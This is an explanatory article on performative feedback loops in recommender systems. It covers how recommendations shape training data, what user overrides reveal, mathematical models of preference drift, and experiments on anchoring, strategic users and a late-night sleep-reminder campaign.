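# Performative feedback loops in recommender systems and learning from user overrides

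## How recommender systems learn from the people they influence

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks options for a person, usually by predicting how the person will respond. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, streaming services to line up songs, and social media companies to fill feeds. The predictions come from a model that engineers fit to records of past behaviour, called training data. On large platforms, most of that behaviour is already a response to recommendations. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) write in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that recommended content now makes up the overwhelming majority of what people consume. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations affect behaviour, behaviour becomes training data, and the retrained system makes the next recommendations. A click in that data may therefore reflect what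 the person wanted, the system's influence, or both.

### One turn of the loop

TikTok's feed plays short videos one after another as the viewer swipes. According to TikTok, its software first retrieves a large number of videos that have passed moderation. Models then predict how likely the viewer is to like, share, skip or finish each video, and to spend a certain amount of time on it. The system combines these predictions into one score per video, sorts the videos by score, replaces some that are too similar to their neighbours, and plays those at the top.

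After recommending a video, the system records how the viewer responds. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that people hardly need to click in a feed that plays by itself, so clicks carry little information about interest and platforms rely mainly on watch time. Watch time is available for nearly every video, but it is an imprecise measure of interest. Ten seconds is almost all of a 12-second clip but an early exit from a 60-second one. When the logged time is longer than the video, the public datasets that researchers use don't show whether the viewer chose to replay it or the app looped it automatically.

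Suppose a new viewer gets a 12-second clip of someone dicing an onion and lets it play twice. The log records 24 seconds of watch time. At the next retraining, the model raises its predicted watch time for this viewer on similar clips, so more cooking videos reach the top of the ranking, and the viewer watches some of those too. The log grows but covers only cooking videos, so it doesn't show how the viewer would have reacted to the bicycle-repair videos they displaced.

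A full cycle of the feedback loop between a recommender and its users can take minutes. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a production system at ByteDance, the company that developed TikTok. One queue logs users' actions and another holds the features, which are the facts about the user and item that the model takes as input. A program matches each action to its features to create a training example, and a training machine updates the model as these examples arrive. The machines that serve recommendations receive many of the new parameters at intervals of minutes. Some actions come late (a shopper may buy an item days after seeing it), so the system keeps the features on disk until the action arrives.

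One viewer's behaviour also changes other people's feeds. In matrix factorization, a classic method that De Pasquale and colleagues describe, the system learns a list of numbers p<sub>u</sub> for each user u and another list q<sub>i</sub> for each item i, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. The predicted score is their inner product:

s(u, i) = p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub>

Playing the onion clip twice changes both the viewer's numbers and the clip's, and the clip's numbers affect its score for every viewer. Newer systems compute these lists of numbers with neural networks and typically still score clips with the inner product.

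### What people do and what they want

Researchers divide the feedback that recommender systems learn from into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is a preference that users state directly, for example by giving a rating or pressing a "not interested" button. Implicit feedback is behaviour from which the system infers a preference, including clicks, watch time, saves and purchases. Explicit feedback takes effort, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo et al., 2025) notes that only a small share of users give it. Large platforms therefore rely mostly on implicit feedback. For this reason, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli et al., 2026) simulates the feedback loop using purchase and listening records rather than ratings. The distinction is less sharp within the systems themselves. TikTok, for example, lists pressing "Not interested" alongside likes and skips among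 the behaviours its models try to predict.

Platforms can log what people do, but this often differs from what people want. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, give the examples of people replying to a post because it made them angry, clicking on something to find out what it is, and watching addictive videos out of temptation. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from the observation that many users regret the time they spend on platforms that infer what they want from their actions. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a model fitted to predict behaviour will lean towards fast emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more alike from person to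 person.

Behaviour is still evidence of preference. Someone who presses "like" on a video is more likely to value it than someone who only clicked on it. Even explicit feedback is an imperfect measure, because people choose what to rate and can see what others thought. An observer with no influence on people's choices would face all these problems, but a recommender system also influences the choices it learns from.

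### Four ways a recommendation enters the data

The simplest influence is exposure, which is what a person is shown as opposed to what they would choose from everything available. People can only respond to what they see, so a missing click may mean that the person was not interested or that the item never appeared. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives a toy example. One viewer likes drama and horror, another likes drama and science fiction, and by chance the system starts both of them on drama. Both rate it highly. The system recommends more drama, gets more high ratings, and comes to treat the two viewers as having the same taste, even though every rating was honest. A system that picked films at random would eventually have tried science fiction and found the difference, but it would also have made many bad recommendations.

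Rank and defaults influence what people choose from the items they see. Items near the top of a list draw disproportionate attention regardless of merit, which researchers call position bias. For example, a shopper who wants any decent kettle buys the first one listed, but would have bought the second if the two had switched places. The ranking determined the purchase without changing the shopper's taste, yet the system still logs the sale as a vote for the first kettle.

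Recommendations sometimes change what a person wants, which is called a preference shift. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of a reader whose opinion on a political issue follows the articles that a news recommender promotes. Preference shifts pose a different problem from exposure or rank, because the later data may accurately reflect an opinion that the reader now holds.

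Finally, users who know that their actions are training data may act with later recommendations in mind, although designers of these systems commonly assume that a person's reaction depends only on the item. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song they like for fear that the app will recommend too many similar songs. Li and colleagues call such behaviour intentional implicit feedback, and give the example of a user who swipes quickly past videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping for something different. In both examples, the user deliberately acts against a preference that has not changed.

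Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops in more detail, according to which part of the system a decision feeds back into. In one of their loops, people whom the system serves badly stop using it. For example, if speakers with a non-native accent give up on a voice assistant, its later training data comes only from native speakers. Pagan and colleagues also stress that several loops can run at once. In practice, this makes it hard to identify what caused a change in behavior. If a user of a platform that displays thumbnails clicked on 10 cooking videos in March and 20 in April, any of the four effects could have produced the rise.

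| What changed in April | Cooking videos shown | Share clicked | Does the user want cooking videos more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure: the system showed more of them | 200, up from 100 | 10%, as before | No |
| Rank: the system moved them to the top of the page | 100, as before | 20%, up from 10% | No |
| Preference shift: March's videos got the user interested in cooking | 100, as before | 20%, up from 10% | Yes |
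| Strategy: the user clicks on them to push celebrity gossip out of the feed | 100, as before | 20%, up from 10% | No |

A platform that counts what it displayed can identify the exposure case, because the share clicked stays at 10%. The other three cases have identical counts. To tell them apart, the platform needs to know what happens when it shuffles the positions, whether the user has also started looking for recipes elsewhere, and whether the clicking stops once the user learns that clicks no longer affect the feed. A model fitted to clicks uses none of this information, so it raises its score for cooking videos in all four cases, and the user sees more of them in May.

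### Overrides

Users override a recommender system when they reject, replace or edit what it recommended. For example, a viewer presses "not interested" on a item in a feed, a driver leaves the route a navigation app suggested, or a doctor prescribes something other than what a clinical support tool recommended. Swiping to the next item in a feed is a borderline case, because every viewer has to swipe eventually.

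Overrides seem to be the best available evidence against a recommender system's own assumptions because users make them despite the system's influence. Rank, defaults and inattention all make users more likely to accept a recommendation, so acceptance may not indicate agreement. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the health company Altitude, describes a hypothetical early-career clinician who accepts 95% of a tool's recommendations. Each acceptance is nearly uninformative because she would have accepted almost anything. When a clinician replaces a recommendation, the record shows which treatment she chose over the recommended one for that patient.

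*Deviation-Based Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2021) applies the same idea to navigation, where an app has traffic data but local drivers know more about the roads. For example, a road may be empty because locals avoid it for its rockfalls. The app detects no traffic and recommends the road, but a local driver takes another route. Since the driver had no better information about traffic, the detour suggests that the app is wrong about the road itself, and the app can correct the error before anyone has an accident there. However, a driver may also leave the route to buy petrol, and an override is informative only if its probability depends on the fact the system is trying to learn. The inference also requires drivers who still judge routes for themselves.

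### A or B

A small calculation shows how much that last condition matters. Suppose half of a system's users prefer option A and half prefer B. In each group, 80% follow any recommendation without thinking, and the other 20% choose what they prefer. If the system recommends A to everyone, the 80% choose A and so do half of the remaining 20%, for a total of 90%. Recommending B to everyone would likewise lead 90% to choose B.

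At the start the system has no data and must guess. Say the guess is A. The log comes back with 90% for A, and a model that reads choices as preferences puts A far ahead, so the retrained system recommends A again and gets 90% again. Had the guess been B, the log would have supported B just as strongly. In each case the forecast is right nine times out of ten, and it is right largely because the system acted on it. (Researchers call a prediction performative when it changes the outcome it predicts.)

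More data does not help. Write f for the share who follow blindly and p for the share who prefer A. When the system recommends A, the share choosing A is

f + (1 − f)p

which here is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The system observes the 0.9 and knows neither f nor p. The same figure would arise if nobody followed blindly and 90% truly preferred A, or if 90% followed blindly and nobody preferred A at all. A million more users would pin down the 0.9 to several decimal places and leave all three stories standing. The first guess can even survive being wrong about everyone: if every user preferred B, recommending A would still bring in 80% for A.

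The overrides do contain the right answer, but it is easy to misread. One user in ten rejects the recommendation, whichever option it was. These users are half of the 20% who were actually choosing, and half is the correct share. But a log of acceptances and overrides does not record who was choosing, so they can look like a small dissatisfied minority of all users.

Barlacchi and colleagues use a similar split in their simulation, where the adoption rate is the probability that a user picks from the recommended list. Their split is less clean than the one in the calculation above, because when a simulated user chooses independently, 40% of the candidates are items that are currently popular with everyone, which recommendations helped to make popular. Recommendations may well have some influence on independent choices on real platforms in the same way.

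In the simple case, the system can separate its influence from users' preferences by recommending B to a random group. Only 10% of that group choose A, compared with 90% of the users to whom it recommends A. A system that recommended only its current best guess, A, would never obtain the 10% figure. The gap of 80 points is f, the share of users who follow the recommendation. The 10% who choose A against the recommendation are (1 − f)p, where p is the share of the remaining users who choose A, so p = 0.1 / 0.2, or one half.

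## Mathematical models of how recommendations change preferences

In the A-or-B example, half of the users preferred A whatever the system recommended. Other models represent a person's interest in something as a number and add a rule for how each recommendation changes that number. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual structure. One equation describes how a recommendation changes the person's internal state, which the system cannot observe, and another describes how that state produces behaviour, such as a click.

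Their small example is about boredom with videos. If x is the viewer's attention span and y is the quality of the video, then

watch time = y × x  
next x = 0.5x + y

Suppose every video has quality 1. Attention settles at 2, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and watch time also settles at 2. If quality drops to 0.5, watch time on the first weaker video falls to 1. But weaker videos replenish less attention, so attention then falls towards 1 and watch time towards 0.5. The viewer's response to a video depends on the videos before it, which a model with fixed tastes would not capture.

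Researchers do not observe interest directly, so they have to choose a rule for how recommendations change it. The results below depend heavily on the rule chosen, and they describe what would happen if people followed it. Experiments are needed to test whether real users follow any of these rules.

### Interest that grows with clicks

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modelled a single user of a system that shows several items at a time. At step t the user's interest in item a is a number μ<sub>t</sub>(a), which is positive for things the user likes and negative for things the user dislikes. The chance of a click is

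σ(μ) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−μ</sup>)

so an interest of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. In their simulations, a click raises interest in the item by an amount δ(a), and if the user ignores the item, interest falls by the same amount. Interest in items that the system did not show stays where it was.

For an item with δ = 0.01, a rise and a fall are equally likely at μ = 0. At μ = 1, the expected change per showing is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about 0.005, and at μ = 3 it is about 0.009. The more the user likes the item, the faster the liking tends to grow. Below zero, mild dislike tends to grow into strong dislike in the same way.

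Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate when it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They measure this distance as ‖μ<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>‖, the square root of the summed squared changes across all items. Interest is weakly degenerate if the distance eventually exceeds any given limit, even if it sometimes falls back (lim sup ‖μ<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>‖ = ∞ with probability 1). It is strongly degenerate if the distance eventually stays above any given limit (lim ‖μ<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>‖ = ∞ with probability 1).

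Two theorems give conditions under which this happens to an item that the system keeps showing forever. Write F(μ, 0) for the probability that interest fails to rise at the next showing when it currently stands at μ. Theorem 1 needs a threshold μ<sub>∘</sub> such that

F(μ, 0) < 1 for all μ ≥ μ<sub>∘</sub>, and F(μ, 0) > 0 for all μ ≤ μ<sub>∘</sub>

together with a continuity condition on the size of the steps. In words, above the threshold there is always some chance that interest rises, and below it there is always some chance that interest falls. Interest is then weakly degenerate. The proof rests on luck: a long enough run of steps in one direction carries interest out of any interval, and with endless showings such a run eventually comes. This is a very mild condition. Even a taste that nearly always drifts back to the middle can meet it, although its large excursions may be astronomically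 rare.

Theorem 2 is the more worrying result. It adds that no single step is larger than some constant c, and that the expected step f̄(μ) points outwards at the extremes:

f̄(μ) > ε for all sufficiently large μ, and f̄(μ) < −ε for all sufficiently negative μ

for some ε > 0. Then μ<sub>t</sub> goes to +∞ or −∞ with probability 1. The click rule above meets these conditions whenever δ is positive, because at high interest nearly every showing brings a click.

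Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommender systems to compare how fast they change a user's interests. Each system showed the user five items per step from a pool of 100, for 5,000 steps. The user's starting interests lay between −1 and 1, and they averaged the results over 30 runs.

| System, from fastest drift to slowest | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows every δ and picks the five largest |
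| Oracle | Knows the user's current interest in every item and picks the five highest |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a plausible click rate for each item, given its record so far, and picks the five highest draws |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Shows every item once, then favours high click rates, with a bonus for items it has rarely shown |
| Random | Picks five items at random |

In every case except the random one, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items. Under random recommendations, interests still drifted, but slowly, because each item came up only once every 20 steps on average.

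The range chosen for δ slightly weakens the result. The researchers drew δ from −0.01 to 0.01 and state that interest in every item diverges, but that follows only for items with positive δ. When δ is negative, clicking an item lowers interest in it and ignoring it when it is shown raises interest, so interest keeps returning towards zero. About half of the simulated items were therefore ones the user would tire of.

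### Accuracy, exploration and new items

An accurate system speeds up drift. The Oracle always shows the items the user is most likely to click, the clicks raise the user's interest in those items, and the items stay at the top of the ranking. A system with a poorer model sometimes shows items the user ignores, which slows the drift.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a recommender that knows the user's current interests perfectly and always shows the top items produces the fastest drift, provided that the fastest-growing interests have already reached the top of the ranking. They call this condition the surfacing assumption, and it can easily fail. Suppose a user starts with an interest of 0.9 in chess videos, with δ = 0.001, and 0.5 in conspiracy videos, with δ = 0.01. An Oracle with one slot would show chess first and probably forever, and 5,000 showings could raise that interest by at most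 5 points. The same number of showings could raise interest in conspiracy videos by up to 50 points, but the Oracle never shows them. The Optimal Oracle picks by δ and would show them from the start.

Random exploration can make interests drift faster. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the Oracle's scores, interests drifted faster over 20,000 steps than they did with no noise. The noise occasionally put a fast-growing item on the list, and interest in it then grew quickly enough to keep it there. With more noise the drift slowed again, because the recommendations were spread across the pool of items. Exploration is the standard remedy for a system that knows too little about its users, such as the one that never showed science fiction to the viewer who liked it, but in this model it also helps the system find the interests that escalate most easily.

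Interests drift only when items are shown repeatedly, so adding new items can prevent drift. With a fixed pool, a system that fills five slots per step forever has to show at least one item infinitely often. If the pool grows at least in proportion to time, the system can cap the number of times it shows any item. In simulations of 10,000 steps, drift stopped under the random system even when the pool grew more slowly than that. It nearly stopped under UCB, because UCB has to try every new item. Thompson sampling needed about five new items per step to stop drift. New items don't help if the system keeps showing the old ones, and both oracles drove interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

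The remedy also relies on the doubtful assumption that interest in one item does not affect interest in any other. If watching an onion video makes someone keener on cooking in general, then a hundred new cooking clips all appeal to that same interest. Jiang and colleagues allow an "item" to be a whole category, but a platform gains new videos every minute and can hardly add new categories that fast.

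### Tastes that spread to similar items

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object to the independence assumption because recommender systems work by generalizing from one item to similar ones. Their model uses matrix factorization, which gives item x a score of s = u · x for user u. Only u changes as the system learns. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability σ(s). It recommends items at random with probabilities proportional to e<sup>βs</sup>, so when β is high, nearly all recommendations are top-scoring items.

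The user in this model reacts a little more strongly than the system predicts:

true probability of liking = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is how easily the user is swayed. The drift function r(s) = 2.33 · s · e<sup>−s²</sup> is positive for items with positive scores, negative for items with negative scores, and close to zero when the user has a firm opinion. The factor α keeps the result between 0 and 1. For an item with s = 0.5 and a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. Because the item gets more likes than predicted, the system raises its score. At the new score, the true chance of a like is again higher than the predicted one.

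Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has only one resting point, u = 0, where the system attributes no tastes to the user. From any other start, u grows longer with every update, provided that the items vary along every dimension. In simulations, the items split into those the user almost always liked and those the user almost never liked. The researchers also gave a simulated user some initial affinity for a small class of problematic items among 100,000. The system recommended that class more and more often, even when it made up only 0.1% of the pool, because recommending harmless items with similar features led to it.

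*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) points out that in this model the system's estimate directly affects the user's true preference, which may get the causation wrong. A change in u changes what the user likes even if the system has not yet shown the item. This assumption also makes the main result less surprising, because the user is by definition always somewhat ahead of the estimate, so the estimate can never catch up.

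Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They selected users for whom borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allow, had averaged more than 25% of the videos shown over a week. For the treatment group, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. Each group had 37,000 users, and the test ran for three weeks. The treated users saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that demoting the videos did not reduce engagement, but it is little evidence about drift, because the experiment did not measure whether users' tastes had changed. Perhaps these users never much wanted the videos and the system had given too much weight to a few clicks. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) mention both this possibility and drift in *When do recommender systems amplify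 user preferences?*, a summary of the same research.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, avoid the causal problem by letting the recommended item itself move the taste. They represent the user's taste p and each item q as arrows of length 1. The affinity p · q runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1 (a perfect match). After the system shows q, the taste becomes

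p + η (p · q) q

rescaled to length 1, where η sets how impressionable the user is. If the user likes the item, the taste turns towards it. If the user dislikes the item, p · q is negative and the taste turns away.

For a worked example, let the first coordinate stand for cooking and the second for sport. A viewer with p = (0.2, 0.98) mostly likes sport and has a slight liking for cooking. The system shows a pure cooking video, q = (1, 0), and η is 0.5. The affinity is 0.2, so the update adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the first coordinate, giving (0.3, 0.98). Dividing by the length of that arrow, 1.025, gives (0.29, 0.96). The next showing starts from an affinity of 0.29 and so pushes harder. Here is what happens if the system simply repeats the video, for this viewer and for one who starts out with a slight dislike of cooking:

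| Times shown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity, starting from a slight liking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.996 |
| Affinity, starting from a slight dislike | −0.20 | −0.29 | −0.42 | −0.57 | −0.84 | −0.996 |

The quantity (p · q)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 shrinks by a factor of exactly (1 + η)² at each step, here from 24 to 10.7 to 4.7.

Ten showings were enough to turn a sports fan into a cooking fan, so the system needed to know very little about the viewer. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a system keeps recommending any item the user likes even slightly, the total gap between the user's ratings and perfect ratings never exceeds a fixed constant. Under this model, high ratings are therefore poor evidence that the system has understood its users. If there are fewer items than users, people with different tastes also converge on whichever item is nearest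 to their tastes, which they call mode collapse.

They then ask how a system could leave tastes alone. It can show a random mix of items on different sides of the user's taste, with probabilities chosen so that the pulls roughly cancel. Always showing the closest available item does not work, because the taste moves to that item. The proof requires a rich enough set of items, a user who becomes less impressionable over time, and knowledge of the taste to be preserved. Randomness can therefore protect a taste in this model only if the probabilities are chosen for that purpose, whereas Jiang and colleagues did not add their noise to preserve tastes.

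### What boredom and older tastes change

Curmei and colleagues criticise the model of Jiang and colleagues for predicting unbounded interest in one kind of content, which they consider implausible. This objection depends partly on the scale used to measure interest. Jiang and colleagues show that their results carry over to a bounded scale, on which a degenerate interest approaches the end of the scale, and the chance of a click cannot exceed 100% on either scale. The substantive disagreement is over whether people end up consuming one kind of content almost exclusively.

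Curmei and colleagues instead draw on psychology. They model the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like what they encounter often, by moving a user's taste a fixed fraction of the way towards each item the system shows. The taste stays within bounds whatever the system recommends, but it can still move a long way. If the system always shows the same item, the taste ends up at that item, even if the user disliked it at first.

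Boredom makes a bigger difference. *Discovery Dynamics* (2022), a paper on music listening, describes a meta-analysis by the psychologist Bornstein in which liking first rises with repeated exposure, then peaks and falls. Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020) model the fall in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*. Each item has a base reward and a satiation level that builds up with each play and fades with rest. Suppose a song gives 10 points of enjoyment when fresh, each play adds 1 unit of satiation, satiation halves at every step, and each unit lowers enjoyment by 4 points. Playing the song repeatedly yields 10, 8, 7, then 6.5 points, falling towards 6. If the system plays something else for one step after the fourth play, the song's next play yields about 8.

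Leqi and colleagues prove that if all songs have the same base reward and users tire of them in the same way, the best policy is to recommend whichever song the user would enjoy most right now. This greedy policy cycles through the whole catalogue, whereas greedy choices narrowed recommendations in the model of Jiang and colleagues. When songs differ, the greedy policy can still overplay a favourite that the user would have enjoyed more after a break. The user's underlying taste never changes, whether the songs are alike or different. Satiation in this model is temporary, so it is not a preference shift, though it can hide or delay one.

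Curmei and colleagues find a third pattern when they simulate a user who reacts to surprise. The user's taste moves towards content that is better than expected and away from content that is worse. Under a greedy system, the user becomes keener on one thing until expectations catch up, then loses interest almost completely, and later starts again with something else. They found no evidence of such swings in the psychology research they reviewed, so they treat the swings as a prediction to check against data from a real platform, but did not check it themselves.

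The models so far also leave out what happens to the user outside the recommender. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, took the model of Jiang and colleagues, made every δ positive, and changed what happens between showings. Random fluctuations in interest that averaged zero did not stop the drift, but occasional resets did, in which the user forgets about an item or finds something better to do. With their average step of 0.005 and a 1% chance of a complete reset at each step, interest can climb for about 99 steps between resets and gains at most about 0.5 on average. Without resets it could gain 25 over 5,000 steps. Users may also resist drift deliberately. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who decide whether to consume a recommendation in order to limit their own drift.

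A steadier restraint is a pull back towards an initial opinion. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model a reader whose opinion on some issue lies between −1 and 1, and a news site whose articles each take one side, a = +1 or a = −1. In one of their settings the opinion o follows

o<sub>t+1</sub> = 0.15 o<sub>0</sub> + 0.70 o<sub>t</sub> + 0.15 a<sub>t</sub>

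The reader clicks more on agreeable headlines, and the site shows the side with the better click record 95% of the time. With an even mix of articles, a reader who starts at 0.3 would end up at 0.15 on average. If the site settles on the positive side, the same reader ends up near 0.6 on average, but early luck with clicks can lead it to settle on the negative side, which leaves the reader near −0.3. The pull back toward the starting opinion prevents runaway change, but recommendations still shift the reader's opinion and, in this example, can even reverse it.

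More randomness helps in this model, but it reduces clicks. If the site shows the less successful side 25% of the time instead of 5%, the reader who would have ended up at 0.6 ends up at 0.4, and the share of headlines clicked falls from 77% to 60%. The odd result about noise does not reappear, probably because there are only two sides and the site tries both at the start, which leaves no faster-growing taste to discover.

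Opinions anchored to inner beliefs are sure to stay bounded only if the system's influence is limited. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model many users who influence one another, hold opinions on several topics and retain some of their inner beliefs. Without recommendations, these opinions settle. The system chooses recommendations to maximise a score that rewards engagement and penalises polarization, overexposure and moving people from where they would otherwise settle. Mariano and Frasca derive a condition under which this score is well behaved, and the penalties it requires rise roughly with the square of the weight on engagement. If the penalties are too small, the highest-scoring recommendations can drive opinions away from inner beliefs without limit. This cannot happen to the reader in the model of Rossi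 and colleagues, where no article is more extreme than +1 or −1, but Mariano and Frasca put no such cap on recommendations.

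## Evidence that recommendations change ratings, choices and opinions

Experiments can test whether recommendations change people, as these models assume, but what researchers can conclude depends on what they vary. If everyone watches the same programme and only a number on the screen differs, that number must have caused any difference in ratings. On a live platform, changing the recommendations also changes what people see, so it is harder to tell whether their preferences have changed.

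### False predictions and people's own ratings

Some sites show users a predicted rating for each item. Cosley and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked people to re-rate films. When they saw no prediction, they gave much the same ratings as before. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their old rating, their new ratings tended to move toward it. But they were rating from memory, and someone who only half remembers a film may reasonably treat the number as a reminder.

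Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, removed the memory problem by testing people who had just watched something for the first time. They were looking for anchoring, a tendency to give answers that are too close to a number one has just seen. In the first of their three laboratory experiments, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them also saw what looked like a personal prediction, which the researchers had set at 1.5 or 4.5 stars regardless of the person's tastes. The 29 people who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 stars on average. The other groups had 28 to 31 people each:

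| When and how the prediction appeared | Average rating after "4.5" | Average rating after "1.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being in early development | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw the number only after the episode shifted their ratings about as much as people who saw it beforehand. The number can't have changed how much the first group enjoyed the episode, because they had already watched it. It probably influenced them when they chose a rating, so this is weak evidence that their preferences changed.

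Adomavicius and colleagues also conclude that people discount a system they consider unreliable. They base this on the gap in the last row, which is not statistically significant. The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment barely supports it. The gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 stars differ by 0.45, and the reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that difference, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their later journal article, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), repeats the conclusion.

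The second experiment used real predictions. For each of 197 people, a recommender system chose a show they had not seen and predicted their rating. The researchers displayed the prediction unchanged, raised by 1.5 stars, lowered by 1.5 stars, or not at all. On average, people who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 stars above the system's true prediction, and people who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 below. Showing the unaltered prediction had no detectable effect on the average rating, which was 0.13 stars above the prediction when people saw it and 0.14 above when they did not. If seeing an accurate prediction pulled ratings towards it, they should have clustered more tightly around it even if the average stayed the same, but they did not.

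In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes. Each person saw 40 jokes with predicted ratings, 30 of which the researchers had raised or lowered by 0.5 to 1.5 stars. People's ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars for each star of added error, and the relationship was roughly linear. The correlation between the added error and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people didn't follow the predictions at all.

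A pull of this size makes a system that learns from ratings look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and the system predicts 4. The person gives it 3.35, so the system records an error of 0.65 stars when its true error is 1. The system can still correct itself. If it predicts 3.35 for a very similar film, the person will rate that film about 3.12, and if it then predicts 3.12 for a third, the rating will be about 3.04. Anchoring therefore slows learning but doesn't prevent it, unless the pull is close to 1, as it was for the users in the A-or-B example who accepted any recommendation.

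These laboratory experiments do a good job of separating the effect of a false prediction on ratings from the effect of exposure, because the prediction did not affect what people watched. But they don't show whether people's tastes changed or only the ratings they gave. To find out, the researchers would have to ask for ratings again some weeks later with no prediction on the screen, or check whether people who saw the high prediction were more likely to choose another episode.

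### Users who know the system is learning

Cen and colleagues, who described the listener skipping a guilty pleasure, tested for such strategic behaviour in a laboratory experiment with a music player they built. They told some participants that the recommendation algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often as the second.

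Participants heard a randomly assigned description, so the groups' tastes in music can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that people with the same preferences can produce different data depending on what they believe about the system. Participants may have been trying to do what the experimenters seemed to want. But Cen and colleagues also varied what participants stood to gain from their later recommendations, and they argue from the responses that a wish to please the experimenters was not the main cause.

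In a survey, nearly half of the participants said they also try to shape their recommendations outside the laboratory. That figure is weaker evidence, because people may misremember how they use an app or describe themselves as more deliberate than they are. A study of real use would have to follow people long enough to see whether they keep up the strategy after learning whether it works.

### Exposure and information on a film site

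Even if a recommendation doesn't change someone's tastes, it can lead them to watch a film by making them aware of it or by convincing them that they would like it. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports a field experiment designed to separate these two effects on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. The researchers randomized at the level of individual films for each user and asked users what they expected of films they had not seen.

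Recommendations increased viewing by more than exposure alone could explain. They also changed what users expected of the films, and those expectations helped explain what users later watched. Users became less uncertain about the films they had been most unsure about, and recommendations led them to look for more information. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a later effort to collect such expectations on MovieLens for over a year, so that other researchers can measure how recommendations influence them.

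This is the clearest field evidence here that recommendations have an effect beyond exposure, but it does not establish that preferences shifted. Someone who loves slow Westerns will be keener to see a film after learning from a recommendation that it is one, even though their tastes haven't changed. To find a change in taste, researchers would need to ask about other films of the same kind, well after the recommendations had stopped, and compare users who had equally good information about those films.

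### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment on a live feed. A Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to bed. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform promoted these videos to a random 10% of its users. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 people from this treatment group and 100,000 from the remaining 90%, all active on the first day.

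The platform promoted the videos by changing the ranking score. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a fixed bonus b to the score of every sleep reminder for treated users:

score = f(user, video, context) + b

The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so each user received at most one promoted video. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day. In the treatment group, 18.5% of users got a reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group.

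The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. The difference in total use settled at about 1% for six weeks and then faded. The reminders had no detectable effect on live streams, which a different part of the app supplies, or on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

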